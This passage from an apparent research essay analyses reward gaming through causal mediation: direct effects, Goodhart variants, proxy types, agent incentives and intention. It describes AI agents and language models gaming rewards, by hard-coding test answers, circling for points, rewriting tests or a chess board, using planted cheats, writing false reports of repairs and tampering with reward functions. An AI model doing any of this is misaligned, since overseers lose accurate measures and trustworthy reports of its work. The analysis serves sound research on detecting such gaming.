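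Some textbooks change the definition so that the direct and indirect effects always add up to the total. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) computes the indirect effect with the decision at its new value, as E[R(d)] − E[R(d, T(d0))]. Patch D then has a direct effect of 8 and an indirect effect of 0, which attributes the whole gain to the bypass. The effects also add up if the indirect effect is kept at the baseline decision and the direct effect is computed with the target at its new value, as E[R(d)] − E[R(d0, T(d))]. Patch D then has a direct effect of 0 and an indirect effect of 8, which makes it as clean as patch A. Epidemiologists had names for this difference before Pearl. According to *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018), Robins and Greenland called the pair that credits the bypass the "pure direct effect" and the "total indirect effect". An additive split has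 to assign the doubly secured tests to one path or the other, and nothing about patch D favours either path.

It is better to report the overlap as its own term. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* describes a method by the statistician Tyler VanderWeele that separates out a mediated interaction, which in the notation used here is

R(d) − R(d0, T(d)) − R(d, T(d0)) + R(d0).

For patch D, the interaction term is 10 − 10 − 10 + 2 = −8, and adding it to the two parts gives the total change in reward, 8 + 8 − 8 = 8. For the other three patches, the term is 0. In the coding example, its size is the number of newly repaired behaviours whose tests would also pass on a stored answer, and those tests could miss next month's faults.

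*Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* criticises calculating each path's percentage contribution by dividing its effect by the sum of all the path effects, because that sum need not equal the total effect. For patch D, this method would attribute half of the gain to the bypass, although the bypass alone was enough to produce all of it.

An interaction can also make the direct and indirect effects both zero when the total effect is not. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example from Pearl and Mackenzie, in which a drug activates a protein and the two must then attack the disease together. Neither does anything alone, so both effects are zero although the drug works. Likewise, a test might pass only if the program performs a behaviour and also lists it as supported. A patch that does both for the eight missing behaviours gains eight passes, with direct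 and indirect effects of 0. The criterion correctly does not classify this patch as gaming, but using a low indirect effect as the sign of gaming would misclassify it.

### One patch under two baselines

Every effect above is relative to d0, which so far has meant leaving the program alone. The developers could instead compare each patch with patch A, the one a conscientious engineer would have submitted.

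| Patch B compared with | Reward under the baseline | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The untouched program | 2 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Patch A | 10 | 0 | −8 | 0 |

Patch B is the pure cheat, but its direct effect is zero under the second baseline. The calculation holds the target at its value under patch A, where the program performs all ten behaviours, and stored answers add nothing to a program that already passes every test. Relative to patch A, patch B left out eight repairs and covered the gap with stored answers. This appears only as an indirect effect of −8, which did not lower the score.

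The other direct effect, with the target at its new value, is 8 for patch B under both baselines, because removing the stored answers would lose eight passes in either case. But it misses the stored answers in patch D, because they duplicate something real. The direct effect with the target at its old value misses stored answers that cover for something missing. For a coding agent, computing both takes a few extra runs of the test suite.

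The choice of baseline can also reverse the sign of the direct effect. If a team is used to patch B and takes it as the baseline, patch C has a direct effect of 5 − 10 = −5. It has five fewer fake passes than B, although three of its passes are still fake.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, use these effects to train agents that have no incentive to exploit a sensitive part of their environment. They note that a path-specific effect can be defined for any default action but that some defaults make more useful comparisons, and they prefer one taken from a trustworthy policy. This suits their purpose, but a trustworthy policy would submit patch A, and using patch A as the baseline for measuring gaming hides patch B's cheat. Doing nothing is a better baseline there, but a chatbot that has to answer a question doesn't have that option.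 Comparing its answer with a refusal, a blank reply or its own average reply would give three different splits.

### What experiments can identify

For the coding agent, one can produce R(d, T(d0)) in practice by undoing the repairs in a patch, keeping the stored answers and running the tests. Most systems are harder to take apart. Pearl gives the example of a drug that causes headaches in some patients, who then take aspirin, which may itself affect the disease. To measure the drug's direct effect, one would have to give each treated patient as much aspirin as he would have taken untreated, which requires observing the same patient both with and without treatment. That is rarely feasible, and even a randomised trial cannot do it by comparing two different groups.

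Averages are sometimes recoverable all the same. If no hidden factor influences any two of the decision, the target and the reward, Pearl's formula is

DE(d0 → d) = Σₜ (E[R | d, t] − E[R | d0, t]) · P(t | d0).

For each value t of the target, one compares the average reward under the two decisions, then weights that comparison by how often the baseline decision produces t.

*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a tutoring policy raised exam performance by about 0.15 standard deviations. The paper splits this gain into a part that runs through students' engagement and a direct effect that does not. Its two estimates of the direct effect are −0.031 and 0.009, and it concludes that engagement accounts for almost all of the gain. However, the intervals are wide, and one reaches 0.139, nearly the size of the whole effect. The split also assumes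 that no unmeasured trait, such as motivation, makes students both more engaged and better at exams, and the paper analyzes how the result changes if one does.

Even when nothing is hidden, experiments cannot always determine the effect that runs through a chosen set of paths. *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) gives the example of the AIDS drug AZT, which can cause pneumonia. Pneumonia affects survival directly and also leads doctors to prescribe antibiotics, which affect survival too. Finding AZT's effect on survival with antibiotic use as it would have been without AZT requires pneumonia to take its value under AZT along the direct path and its value without AZT along the path through antibiotics. The paper calls such a variable a recanting witness, by comparison with a witness who changes their story. It proves that no set of experiments can determine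 the effect if a variable lies on a counted route from the decision and has both a counted path and an excluded path from there to the outcome. Experiments suffice if there is no such variable and no hidden factor influences two variables at once.

The proof uses two small models with a treatment and a binary variable W. In the first model, the treatment flips W in everyone. In the second, it flips W in one person out of three and does nothing to the others. In both models, W equals 1 in two thirds of people without treatment and in one third with it, so every experiment gives the same result. The path-specific effect depends on how each person's value of W with treatment relates to their value without it, and that differs between the models.

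The causal diagram for a coding agent can easily contain a recanting witness. Suppose the decision is whether the agent opens the test files before it starts work, and let W be how much it learns about their contents. This knowledge helps it both repair the right behaviours and store answers. To define the direct effect of opening the files, W would have to be high for the stored answers and low for the repairs at the same time. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) covers diagrams of this shape. Under standard assumptions, one can estimate the combined effect of the two routes that start through W, but not each route separately. The developers could learn how much reward the agent gains from knowing the tests, but not how much of it comes from better repairs and how much from cheating. They can avoid the problem by treating the finished patch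 as the decision, since they can separate its repairs from its stored answers, but then the analysis no longer covers the choice to open the files.

This problem is common for agents that act over many steps. Farquhar and colleagues observe that the state of the environment after the first step influences later events on both the counted and the excluded routes, so experiments cannot identify the routes' effects when there is more than one step.

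Some methods can identify the effect, but each has limitations. Avin and colleagues note that the effect is identifiable in linear models, but pass-or-fail tests are not linear. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) describes assumptions, including independence between variables in different counterfactual worlds, that identify one path effect. Nobody can check this independence directly, because nobody observes two worlds at once. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that designers can build the independence into a simulator, which helps to the extent that the simulator resembles the environment where the agent will work.

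A different response is to require an intervention that someone could carry out. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) argues that a natural direct effect is empirically meaningful only if it is clear how to perform the interventions behind it. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) redraws the diagram so that each arrow out of the decision has its own copy of the decision. It shows that experiments or data identify a path-specific effect exactly when they identify the effect of the matching intervention on the redrawn diagram. A patch nearly meets this requirement, because one can apply its repairs and stored answers separately. It is much less clear what it would mean to give a chatbot's answer the tone of one reply and the correctness of another.

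### Luck and bypasses

Measurement noise can also raise the reward without raising the target. Suppose the fifth test, which checks one of the missing behaviours, passes by chance in one run out of five. The untouched program passed two tests yesterday. Today an agent submits a patch that changes only a comment, the fifth test happens to pass, and the score rises to 3. The target has not risen, so the patch counts as gaming under the divergence test.

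The direct effect is 3 − 3 = 0. Both terms use the same background variables, so the baseline also includes today's lucky pass. In the diagram, luck is a background variable with an arrow into R and no arrow from D.

Now suppose the agent can resubmit, and its reward is the best score of up to ten runs. The fifth test will pass at least once with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.89, compared with 0.2 for a single run. Each run's outcome is still luck, but the agent chooses how many runs to make, so resubmitting has a direct effect of about 0.69 of a test. A bypass differs from noise in that the agent's decision changes how much reward arrives without the target. This matches the first of two conditions that Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) set for an instrumental goal in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. The agent must be able to cause the event, which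 rules out luck, and the event must raise the agent's observed reward, which luck can do.

Noise can still create a bypass while a designer is building the reward. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates people who judge answers only by their content. A hidden factor, user engagement, makes answers both better and longer. A reward model learns to predict the judgements from an answer's length and a noisy measure of its content. Because the measure is imperfect and long answers tend to be good, the model uses length to compensate for the measurement error, giving length a weight of about 0.53. Padding an answer does not change the error in its content score, so that error cancels out of the direct effect, but each unit of extra length still adds about 0.53 to the reward. Statistically removing the influence of length from the other variables first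 reduces the weight to about zero.

A direct effect can also be accidental. If an honest repair makes the program faster, a test with a time limit may pass more often, and the extra reward counts as a direct effect because the patch caused it. The effect would be the same size if the agent had sped up the program only to pass that test, so its size doesn't show whether the agent acted because of the bypass.

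## Rewards that do not depend on the target at all

In the coding example, a test can pass because the program does the right thing, so the target has an arrow into the reward. Similarly, the temperature of a room causes a thermometer's reading, although someone can also raise the reading by holding a match to the bulb.

Many rewards measure a cause of the target or something correlated with it. The causal graph then has no arrow from the target to the reward, so holding the target fixed does not change the reward. Every gain in reward therefore counts as a direct effect, even if the agent earned it legitimately.

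### Causal Goodhart

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being good once people optimise for it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) expands on an earlier discussion by Garrabrant (2017) and distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law. The relevant one is causal Goodhart, in which someone acts on a proxy in a way that breaks its link with the goal.

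Causal Goodhart requires an intervention, so selecting cases where the proxy is already high does not produce it. In the skill-first world of the hiring example, asking applicants to do more open-source work does not improve their skill, but a company that picks those who already contribute most gets better engineers on average.

Manheim and Garrabrant describe three versions. In metric manipulation, someone sets the proxy directly, like a teacher who changes students' grades. In an intermediary intervention, someone sets a variable through which the goal affects the proxy. The thermometer example fits both, because the goal would cause the proxy if nobody interfered. In a shared cause intervention, someone sets a variable that causes both the goal and the proxy. For example, a teacher who trains general test-taking skills may raise students' scores on two tests, but the scores will then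 correlate less than before. The goal may well improve in this case, even though it never caused the proxy.

### Parents, siblings, children and strangers

Later work on causal diagrams classifies proxies by their position relative to the goal. A child proxy is an effect of the goal, like the thermometer reading. A parent proxy is a cause of the goal, and a sibling proxy shares a cause with it. A disconnected proxy correlated with the goal in past data only by chance. Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, in *On the strength of goodhart's law*, use a different classification, with the shared cause as the classic case and two further structures called mirror confounding and cascading. They conclude that a system that ignores causal structure when learning can end up optimising a proxy misaligned with the goal.

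Designers often choose a parent proxy on purpose. To win the dungeon game NetHack, a player must fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and return to the surface. Agents win so rarely that a reward for winning would teach them nothing, as Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Finds A Way*. Researchers therefore commonly train them on the game's score, which rises when they kill monsters, collect gold or go deeper. Very little of the score depends on winning, because even a player who wins earns most of it beforehand. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters there.

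*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) gives a method for choosing upstream variables to reward. It arranges the possible outcomes in a causal graph and lets an upstream outcome stand in for those it causes, because measuring each outcome takes resources. This may be a sensible way to reduce measurement, but the route definition doesn't work for a reward placed upstream of its target.

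*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) gives an example of a sibling proxy. Careful development produces both correct code and unit tests, which are small checks on parts of a program, but a language model can write passing tests without that care. If developers reward the number of tests written, even a careful engineer's reward doesn't depend on her code being correct, because she would get the same reward for the same tests if the code were wrong. The paper also calls tests a symptom of good code, which would make them a child proxy. Whether an honest engineer counts as gaming depends on which description is right.

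A reward can also combine variables that have different causal relationships to the target. In the simulated reward model from *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, the noisy content measure is a child of an answer's true quality, and length is a sibling of true quality.

As an example of a disconnected proxy, suppose a program's even-numbered releases happened to have fewer faults, and the developers start rewarding the agent for even version numbers. An agent that repairs eight behaviours and calls the result version 12 gets its whole reward from the number, so an agent that repairs nothing and chooses the same number gets the same reward.

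An agent can also confuse correlation with causation when its reward is correct. Ashton's *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's Law and Reinforcement Learning* gives a simple example in which the agent can influence a variable that correlates with its goal but does not reliably cause it. An off-policy algorithm, which can learn from behaviour other than its current policy, made this mistake, but an on-policy algorithm, which learns from its current policy, did not. The mistake is about how to get the reward, so it isn't gaming.

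### The boat race

CoastRunners is a boat-racing video game. Most people take the aim to be finishing quickly and ahead of the others, but players score points by hitting pylons along the route. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that the company trained on the game's score. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and keep knocking over the same three pylons just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but on average it scored 20% more than human players.

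Krakovna and colleagues describe the points as a shaping reward, which is a reward for steps on the way to solving a task. Strictly, hitting pylons and finishing are causal siblings, since sailing along the course causes both and a boat could finish without touching any pylons.

Let T be whether the boat finishes, and let the baseline be a boat that never leaves the start. A human player who sails the course, hits the pylons on her way and crosses the line has T = 1. If we hold T at its baseline value of 0, she keeps all her points, because finishing earns none. Her direct effect on the score therefore equals her total effect. The same is true of the boat in the lagoon, so both count as gaming under the route definition.

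Dharna and colleagues suggest that the agent would probably not have learned to go in circles if the pylons had been in slightly different places or the course had no lagoon. The best way to score might then have been to sail the course and finish, and the score would have worked well as a reward. But finishing would still have earned no points, so the route definition would count that run as gaming too.

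Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) rebuilt the problem in *AI Safety Gridworlds* on a board small enough to work through by hand. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reproduces the layout, a ring of eight cells around a wall. The four corner cells are plain, and each of the four cells between them has an arrow pointing clockwise. The agent starts in a corner, gains 3 points whenever it enters an arrow cell in the direction of the arrow, and loses 1 point on every step.

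An agent can sail clockwise around the ring or step on and off a single arrow cell. Either way, it gains 3 on every second step and loses 1 on every step, so over 50 steps it collects 25 × 3 − 50 = 25. An agent that steers into the wall throughout stays in place and collects −50, so both strategies gain 75 over that baseline. If T is the number of laps completed, T has no causal arrow into the reward, so the direct effect is also 75 for both.

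In Çağatan and Zhao (2026), *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, language models played this game as text for 50 steps, with a hidden score measuring net progress around the ring. Models with seven and fourteen billion parameters, trained on the visible reward, reached about 22 on it with hidden scores near 0. A larger model with no training on the game sailed laps and averaged 24.07 on the visible reward and 48.42 on the hidden score. The two behaviours are hard to distinguish by visible reward alone. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) needed well-behaved boats for another purpose and trained them on the true return, because agents trained on the visible reward discover the exploit by themselves.

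### Falling back on the total effect

One repair is to ignore how the reward came about and use the total effect on the target. Sailing raises the number of laps from 0 to 6, while stepping back and forth leaves it at 0, so only stepping back and forth counts as gaming. This repair also works for the even version numbers, because it does not require any causal arrow into the reward.

But it loses everything gained by splitting the reward. Suppose a boat sails three laps and then steps on and off one arrow cell for the remaining 26 steps. It has completed three laps, so it counts as honest, just as patch C did with its three stored answers. Something similar happened in one run of Çağatan and Zhao's experiment. GPT-5-mini moved around the board for 36 steps and then kept going back and forth between two cells, even though its reasoning included a note that it had been oscillating.

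### Choosing a target further upstream

The other repair is to replace the target with a variable that does lie upstream of the reward. Net progress along the course is a natural choice in the boat race, because it is the shared cause of the laps and the honest points. Let N be the number of clockwise steps minus the number of anticlockwise ones. A boat that starts in a corner and makes an even number of net steps N has to enter N/2 arrow cells. If B is the number of extra entries it makes by doubling back, its reward over 50 steps is

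R = 3(N/2 + B) − 50.

N now has an arrow into R, and B is on the bypass route. To calculate the direct effect, we set N to 0 and keep B.

| Run of 50 steps | N | B | Laps completed | Reward | Direct effect if the target is laps | Direct effect if the target is N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying in place (d0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −50 | – | – |
| Sailing clockwise throughout | 50 | 0 | 6 | 25 | 75 | 0 |
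| Stepping on and off one arrow cell | 0 | 25 | 0 | 25 | 75 | 75 |
| Three laps, then on and off one arrow cell | 24 | 13 | 3 | 25 | 75 | 39 |

With N as the target, the direct effect separates the honest run from the exploit and gives the mixed run partial credit. We can also roughly estimate it for GPT-5-mini, which averaged a visible reward of 9.43 and a hidden score of 12.66. That reward implies about 20 arrow-cell entries per run, and net progress accounts for only about six of them. So about two-thirds of its gain over staying in place came from doubling back.

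The same repair works for a cooperative version of the strategy game StarCraft II that Dharna and colleagues describe. Its designers rewarded agents for damaging enemy units, some of which have regenerating shields. The agents learned to let the shields recover and then damage them again. The net loss of enemy health could serve as N, with damage to regrown shields on the bypass route.

This repair replaces the designer's goal, a fast finish, with progress, which is only a step towards it. When the target is progress, the direct effect is 0 for a boat that sails most of the course, collects its points and stops just before the line. It is also 0 for a boat that finishes last.

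The result also depends heavily on which variable replaces the target. If we choose the number of arrow cells entered, every run in the table has a direct effect of 0 and none counts as gaming, but if we choose laps, they all do. The diagram gives no reason to prefer net progress to either, so critics can say that choosing it reintroduces the designer's intent.

Sometimes no variable works as the target. For example, the developers don't care about anything upstream of an even version number. In NetHack, the target could be the depth the agent has reached, but a player has to kill monsters to become strong enough to go deeper. The points for those kills would then count as a bypass, just like the points earned by an agent that never leaves the early levels.

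### When the route definition applies

The definition requires the intervention to be upstream of the target and the target to be upstream of its measure, as Mateusz explains in a post written at the research organisation Convergence Analysis. In his scheme, a direct connection from intervention to measure that bypasses the target causes regressional Goodhart, which most researchers associate with noise. Hard-coded answers would fall into that category, whereas Manheim and Garrabrant would call them metric manipulation, a kind of causal Goodhart.

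An arrow from the target to the reward is necessary but not enough. Suppose Leike and colleagues had added a bonus of 1 for each completed lap. There would then be an arrow from laps to the reward, and the boat that sails throughout would gain 81 over the baseline. But 75 of that would be a direct effect, so about 93% of an honest run's gain would count as gaming.

The condition is therefore that honest behaviour must earn its reward mostly through the target. If d is a decision that the designer accepts as honest, E[R(d)] − E[R(d0)] should be well above zero and DE(d0 → d) should be close to zero. For patch A, which makes only genuine repairs, these values are 8 and 0. For the boat that sails throughout, they are 75 and 75 when the target is laps, and 75 and 0 when it is net progress. Designers can check this on a single honest example before applying the definition to other cases.

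## From an open route to an agent that acts because of it

When people say that an agent games its reward, they may mean any of three things:

- A bypass route exists, so the agent could raise its reward without changing the target.
- The agent's best policy profits from the bypass.
- The agent chose its act because of the bypass.

A direct effect can be accidental, as with the honest repair that happened to help a program pass a timed test, so it does not show which of these is true. The difference matters to developers because an agent that acts in order to use a bypass will probably look for another when they close it.

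### When the best policy profits

Everitt and colleagues defined the instrumental control incentive, mentioned earlier, to make the claim about profit exact. Let X be any variable, d\* a best decision for the agent, and U its total payoff. Write U(d\*, X(d)) for the payoff if the agent takes d\* but X has the value it would have had under another decision d. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every best policy,

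E[U(d\*, X(d))] ≠ E[U(d\*)].

Both averages are conditional on what the agent observes when it decides. The definition does not specify d, but it most naturally means that the two sides must differ for at least one decision. Their difference is Pearl's indirect effect through X, with the agent's best decision as the baseline instead of d0.

An agent can have an instrumental control incentive only on variables that its actions can affect. A recommendation system would get more clicks if it could choose the opinions its users held before they saw any posts, but the posts it shows cannot change those opinions, so it has no instrumental control incentive on them. It can have one on the opinions users hold afterwards.

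The diagram alone shows whether an instrumental control incentive on X is possible. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram admits one exactly when it has a directed path from the decision through X to a utility node. If no path leads from the decision to X, X has the same value whatever the agent does. If no path leads from X to a utility node, changing X cannot change the payoff. In either case the two sides of the formula are equal.

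In the other half of the theorem, "admits" means only that some set of equations compatible with the diagram produces the incentive. The equations of the system in question may not produce it. An arrow allows one variable to influence another, but the second variable's equation need not depend on the first. In their work on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues therefore conclude that a diagram can show that an instrumental goal is absent but never that one is present.

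The diagram of the coding example doesn't show which patch the agent will choose, which depends on the utility of passing tests and the effort each patch takes. Passing eight more tests is worth 8 to the agent. Hard-coding the eight answers takes 1 unit of effort and repairing the eight behaviours takes 5, with each spread evenly over the eight. Formally, effort is a second utility node with an arrow from the decision node D. Patch B, the pure cheat, has a net utility of 8 − 1 = 7, while patch A, the honest repair, has 8 − 5 = 3. Patches C and D have 4.5 and 2, so the agent hard-codes.

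To check for an incentive on the stored answers S, we keep patch B but give S the value it would have had if the agent had done nothing. The eight tests then fail and the payoff drops from 7 to −1, so there is an incentive on S. To check the target T, we keep patch B but give T the value it would have had under patch A. All ten tests already passed, so the payoff stays at 7 and there is no incentive on T, even though T also lies on a route to the reward.

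If a maintainer deletes stored answers before the tests run, patch B yields −1 and patch A still yields 3, so the agent repairs the program. The agent would also repair the program with the bypass open if the deduction for repairs were only 0.5, because patch A would then yield 7.5 and patch B would yield 7. Adding stored answers to patch A would gain nothing, so there would no longer be an incentive on S. Undoing the repairs would lose eight passes, so there would be an incentive on T. The smaller deduction changes these incentives without changing the diagram.

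Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, varied how hard it was for language models to win text games such as Wordle and how hard it was to cheat. They gave the models a file system containing planted ways to cheat, including a file with the solution, and software recorded every use of a planted cheat. Most models cheated more often when the games were harder, for instance when they had fewer guesses. The models cheated less when the solution file was harder to reach because it was buried among decoys or encrypted. An agent that weighed the effort of playing against the effort of cheating would behave like this, although a harder game may also just produce more failures and more wandering through the files.

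### Reasons for an act

According to *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), an incentive that does not enter an agent's decision problem has no effect on what the agent does. To show that an agent acts because of a profitable bypass, and not just that the bypass exists, one needs an account of what it is to act for a reason.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention using the same models. Roughly, an agent intended its action to cause an outcome if another action would become just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to cause that outcome too. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If Bob were sure to get the money anyway, he would no longer want the fire, so he intended to get the money. If Alice's car were sure to be destroyed anyway, he would still want the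 fire, so he did not intend to destroy it.

The formal definition compares the agent's decision d with an alternative d′. It looks for a set of variables Y such that

E[U(d)] ≤ E[U(d′, Y(d))],

where the right-hand side is the payoff from the alternative if the variables in Y still took the values they have under d. The set must be minimal, meaning that the inequality fails if we drop any variable from it. The agent intended the outcomes of the variables in such a set.

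Minimal sets matter because an agent can have several reasons, none of them enough alone. Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to reduce her taxes, but she wouldn't give for just one of these benefits. If she were guaranteed all three whether or not she gave, keeping the money would be just as good. Giving also puts her on the charity's mailing list, but the minimal set excludes this because guaranteeing it adds nothing.

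If repairing the program takes 5 off the payoff, the agent submits patch B, for a payoff of 7. If the eight answers were guaranteed to be stored, it would do nothing and get 8, so it intended to store them. If repairing the program takes only 0.5 off the payoff, the agent submits patch A, for a payoff of 7.5. If the repairs were guaranteed, it would again do nothing and get 8, so it intended the repairs. It intended them only as a means to the reward, and would leave the program broken if all the tests already passed.

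Patch C resembles Alice's donation. Suppose that repairing a behaviour lowers the agent's payoff by 0.1 for five of the behaviours and by 1.5 for the other three. The agent's best choice is to repair the five and hard-code the three, which lowers its payoff by 0.875 in total and leaves it with 7.125. Doing nothing would be worth only 5 if the repairs alone were guaranteed, and 3 if the hard-coded answers alone were. With both guaranteed, it would be worth 8, which is more than 7.125, so the agent intended both.

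Patch D is a harder case. At the original costs, no payoff-maximising agent would submit it, because the agent would incur two costs for the same passes. But suppose the agent repairs programs with a tool that stores test answers automatically. Patch D then costs 0.5, and patch A costs 1 because the agent has to remove the stored answers. The payoff is 7.5 for patch D and 7 each for patches A and B.

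| Costs | Best choice | Incentive on stored answers (S) | Incentive on repairs (T) | Stored answers intended | Repairs intended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs 5, hard-coding 1 | Patch B | yes | no | yes | no |
| Repairs 0.5, hard-coding 1 | Patch A | no | yes | no | yes |
| Five cheap repairs, three expensive ones | Patch C | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Repairs 0.5, with answers stored automatically | Patch D | no | no | yes | yes |

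In the last row the two definitions disagree completely. Taking away either the stored answers or the repairs would lose no passes, so there is no incentive on either. Guaranteeing either one would make doing nothing worth 8, so the agent counts as intending both. This looks wrong for the stored answers, because the tool produces them as a by-product and the agent would have made the same choice without them. Ward and colleagues meant their definition to exclude side effects, and it does exclude the state of Alice's car, because that has no effect on Bob's payoff. But it doesn't exclude a side effect that would have been enough to earn the reward.

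The verdict also depends on which alternatives one considers. If the only alternative to patch B is patch A, guaranteeing the stored answers leaves patch A's payoff at 3, while guaranteeing that patch A took only 1 unit of effort would raise its payoff to 7. So the agent chooses hard-coding over doing nothing because of the passes, and over repairing because of the saved effort.

Ward and colleagues also define intention relative to particular occasions. If the fifth test passes by luck today, an agent that stored the test's answer did not intentionally cause the pass, because the test would have passed whatever the agent did. This improves on an earlier definition by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, under which an agent can intend outcomes it cannot influence, provided they are the best possible.

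The definition of intention has the same graphical criterion as the instrumental control incentive. An agent can intend an outcome only if the outcome lies on a directed path from its decision to its utility. For any diagram with such a path, some set of equations makes the outcome intended, but the diagram alone doesn't establish that the agent intends it.

### Objections to giving trained systems reasons

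The definition applies to the agent's own model of the world. Ward and colleagues illustrate this with an example from philosophy. Louis sets out to kill his uncle, loses control of his car on the way and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. He does not intend this killing, because in his model the pedestrian is someone else. Similarly, an agent that doesn't know its repair tool stores answers does not intend to store them, although patch D looks the same whether or not the agent knows.

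An AI system's model of the world is hard to read, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural version. An observer fixes an outcome in the environment and sees whether the system's behaviour changes. The two versions agree if the system performs as well as possible under every such intervention and switches behaviour only when the new behaviour does strictly better.

They apply the test to CoinRun, a video game in which an agent should collect a coin. They trained one agent with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When they then put the coin in front of the agent, it still went on to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not enough to explain its behaviour. An agent trained with coins in varied places did change course. They also apply the test to the language model GPT-4. When a user described a heart attack and asked about taking aspirin, the model urged the user to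 call for help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, the model recommended the aspirin instead, which suggests that it had intended to get the user medical help. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) builds benchmarks on the same test.

Another of Ward and colleagues' examples shows a weakness in this test. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added "I already know how to make C-4". Read naively, the test would lead us to conclude that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, since it stopped once the user already knew. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised the instructions until the user named the explosive, or that the name may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm. Either way, the added sentence did more than hold the user's knowledge fixed. The same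 problem could arise when a developer tells a coding agent that the tests will pass regardless, because the agent may take this as a hint that someone is watching.

A more basic objection is that many trained systems have no model for the definition to apply to. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) considers agents that learn which actions have paid off without learning how their environment works. It uses the legal philosopher R. A. Duff's account, on which someone acts with the intention of bringing about a result if they want it, believe that the act might bring it about, and act because of that belief. Reward could stand in for wanting, and training does make an action more frequent when it leads to reward more often. But the paper concedes that calling this learned tendency a belief may stretch the word too far. Everitt and colleagues, writing on tampering,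 avoid the question by noting that competence often comes before comprehension, so a system can exploit a bypass without understanding it.

The evidence about language models may also have simpler explanations. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare research on AI "scheming" with the attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language, in which researchers read too much into anecdotes and ran few controls. They criticise a study of models that cheat at chess for counting some unexpected moves as hacks when the model may just have played badly. They do accept that one model cheated, since it tried to rewrite the board in 74% of its games. They also compare a language model to an actor, whose willingness to play a gangster reveals little about what the actor wants. A 2026 review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, finds no strong evidence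 that language models have the intentionality people ascribe to them.

Roth and colleagues give two reasons to think that the cheating in their games is deliberate. The models' written reasoning sometimes acknowledges the rules and dismisses legitimate options before the model cheats, and a model that has cheated once almost always cheats again in later games. Neither reason is conclusive. Summerfield and colleagues point to research in which models that used a hint mentioned it in their reasoning only 20–30% of the time, so written reasoning is an unreliable record of what produced an answer. The repeated cheating might come from a model's tendency to continue a pattern already in its context. Roth and colleagues also concede that an agent may open a file out of curiosity or trigger a planted bug by accident.

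Some causes of cheating do not look like reasons to cheat. *Breaking Bad* (2026) identifies a direction in models' internal activity that tracks how badly a task is going, without using any examples of cheating. Shifting activity slightly in the opposite direction cut the rate of cheating on one benchmark from 97% to 39%, although the rewards for cheating and for honest work did not change. The paper suggests that impossible tasks create something like pressure. But in one of its three models, the signal identified failing runs without separating those that cheated from those that did not. Roth and colleagues also found that telling models they would be replaced if they lost had little effect on cheating, and two models cheated less.

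*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) reads Ward's definition as behavioural rather than mentalistic. On this reading, the claim that a coding agent hard-coded answers because of the bypass is a prediction that it would stop if the passes were guaranteed. Developers can check that prediction whether or not the agent has beliefs. This reading leaves out some of what people ordinarily mean by a reason. However, there is no agreed formal definition of a reason, and *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) recalls that a standard textbook on multi-agent systems called the attempt to find one "the road to hell".

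### Where the bypass joins the reward

Even without knowing an agent's reasons, one can ask which part of the reward process the bypass exploits.

| Place of the bypass | Path in the diagram | What a coding agent might do |
|---|---|---|
| Misdescribed reward | decision → state of the world → reward | Store the answers that the tests look for |
| The reward function | decision → reward function → reward | Rewrite the tests so that they accept anything |
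| The reward function's inputs | decision → observation → reward | Point the tests at a copy of somebody else's working program |
| The human judge | decision → what the judge thinks → reward | Write a convincing report about repairs it never made |

With a misdescribed reward, the reward function receives accurate information and computes what its designers wrote, but it gives high reward to states they did not want. The boat that circled the lagoon is an example.

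Everitt and colleagues use "tampering" only for influence on the reward process itself. Their running example is a grid on which an agent should push diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area. In one version the reward function starts out wrong, with a reward of 1 for each rock and a penalty of 1 for each diamond. The agent can get the reward function corrected by walking over the square where the user stands. Two other squares each flip the sign of one of these rewards. An ordinary reward-maximising agent does best by making both rewards positive and collecting rocks as well as diamonds.

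The intended path runs from the agent's action to the position of the diamonds to the reward, and the tampering path runs from the action to the reward function to the reward. However, nothing in the grid marks two of its squares as a reward function. Someone has to interpret them that way and state when the function should come to match the intended one, for example when the agent does not walk around the user to avoid correction. Everitt and colleagues therefore say that one cannot identify this kind of tampering from an ordinary description of the environment.

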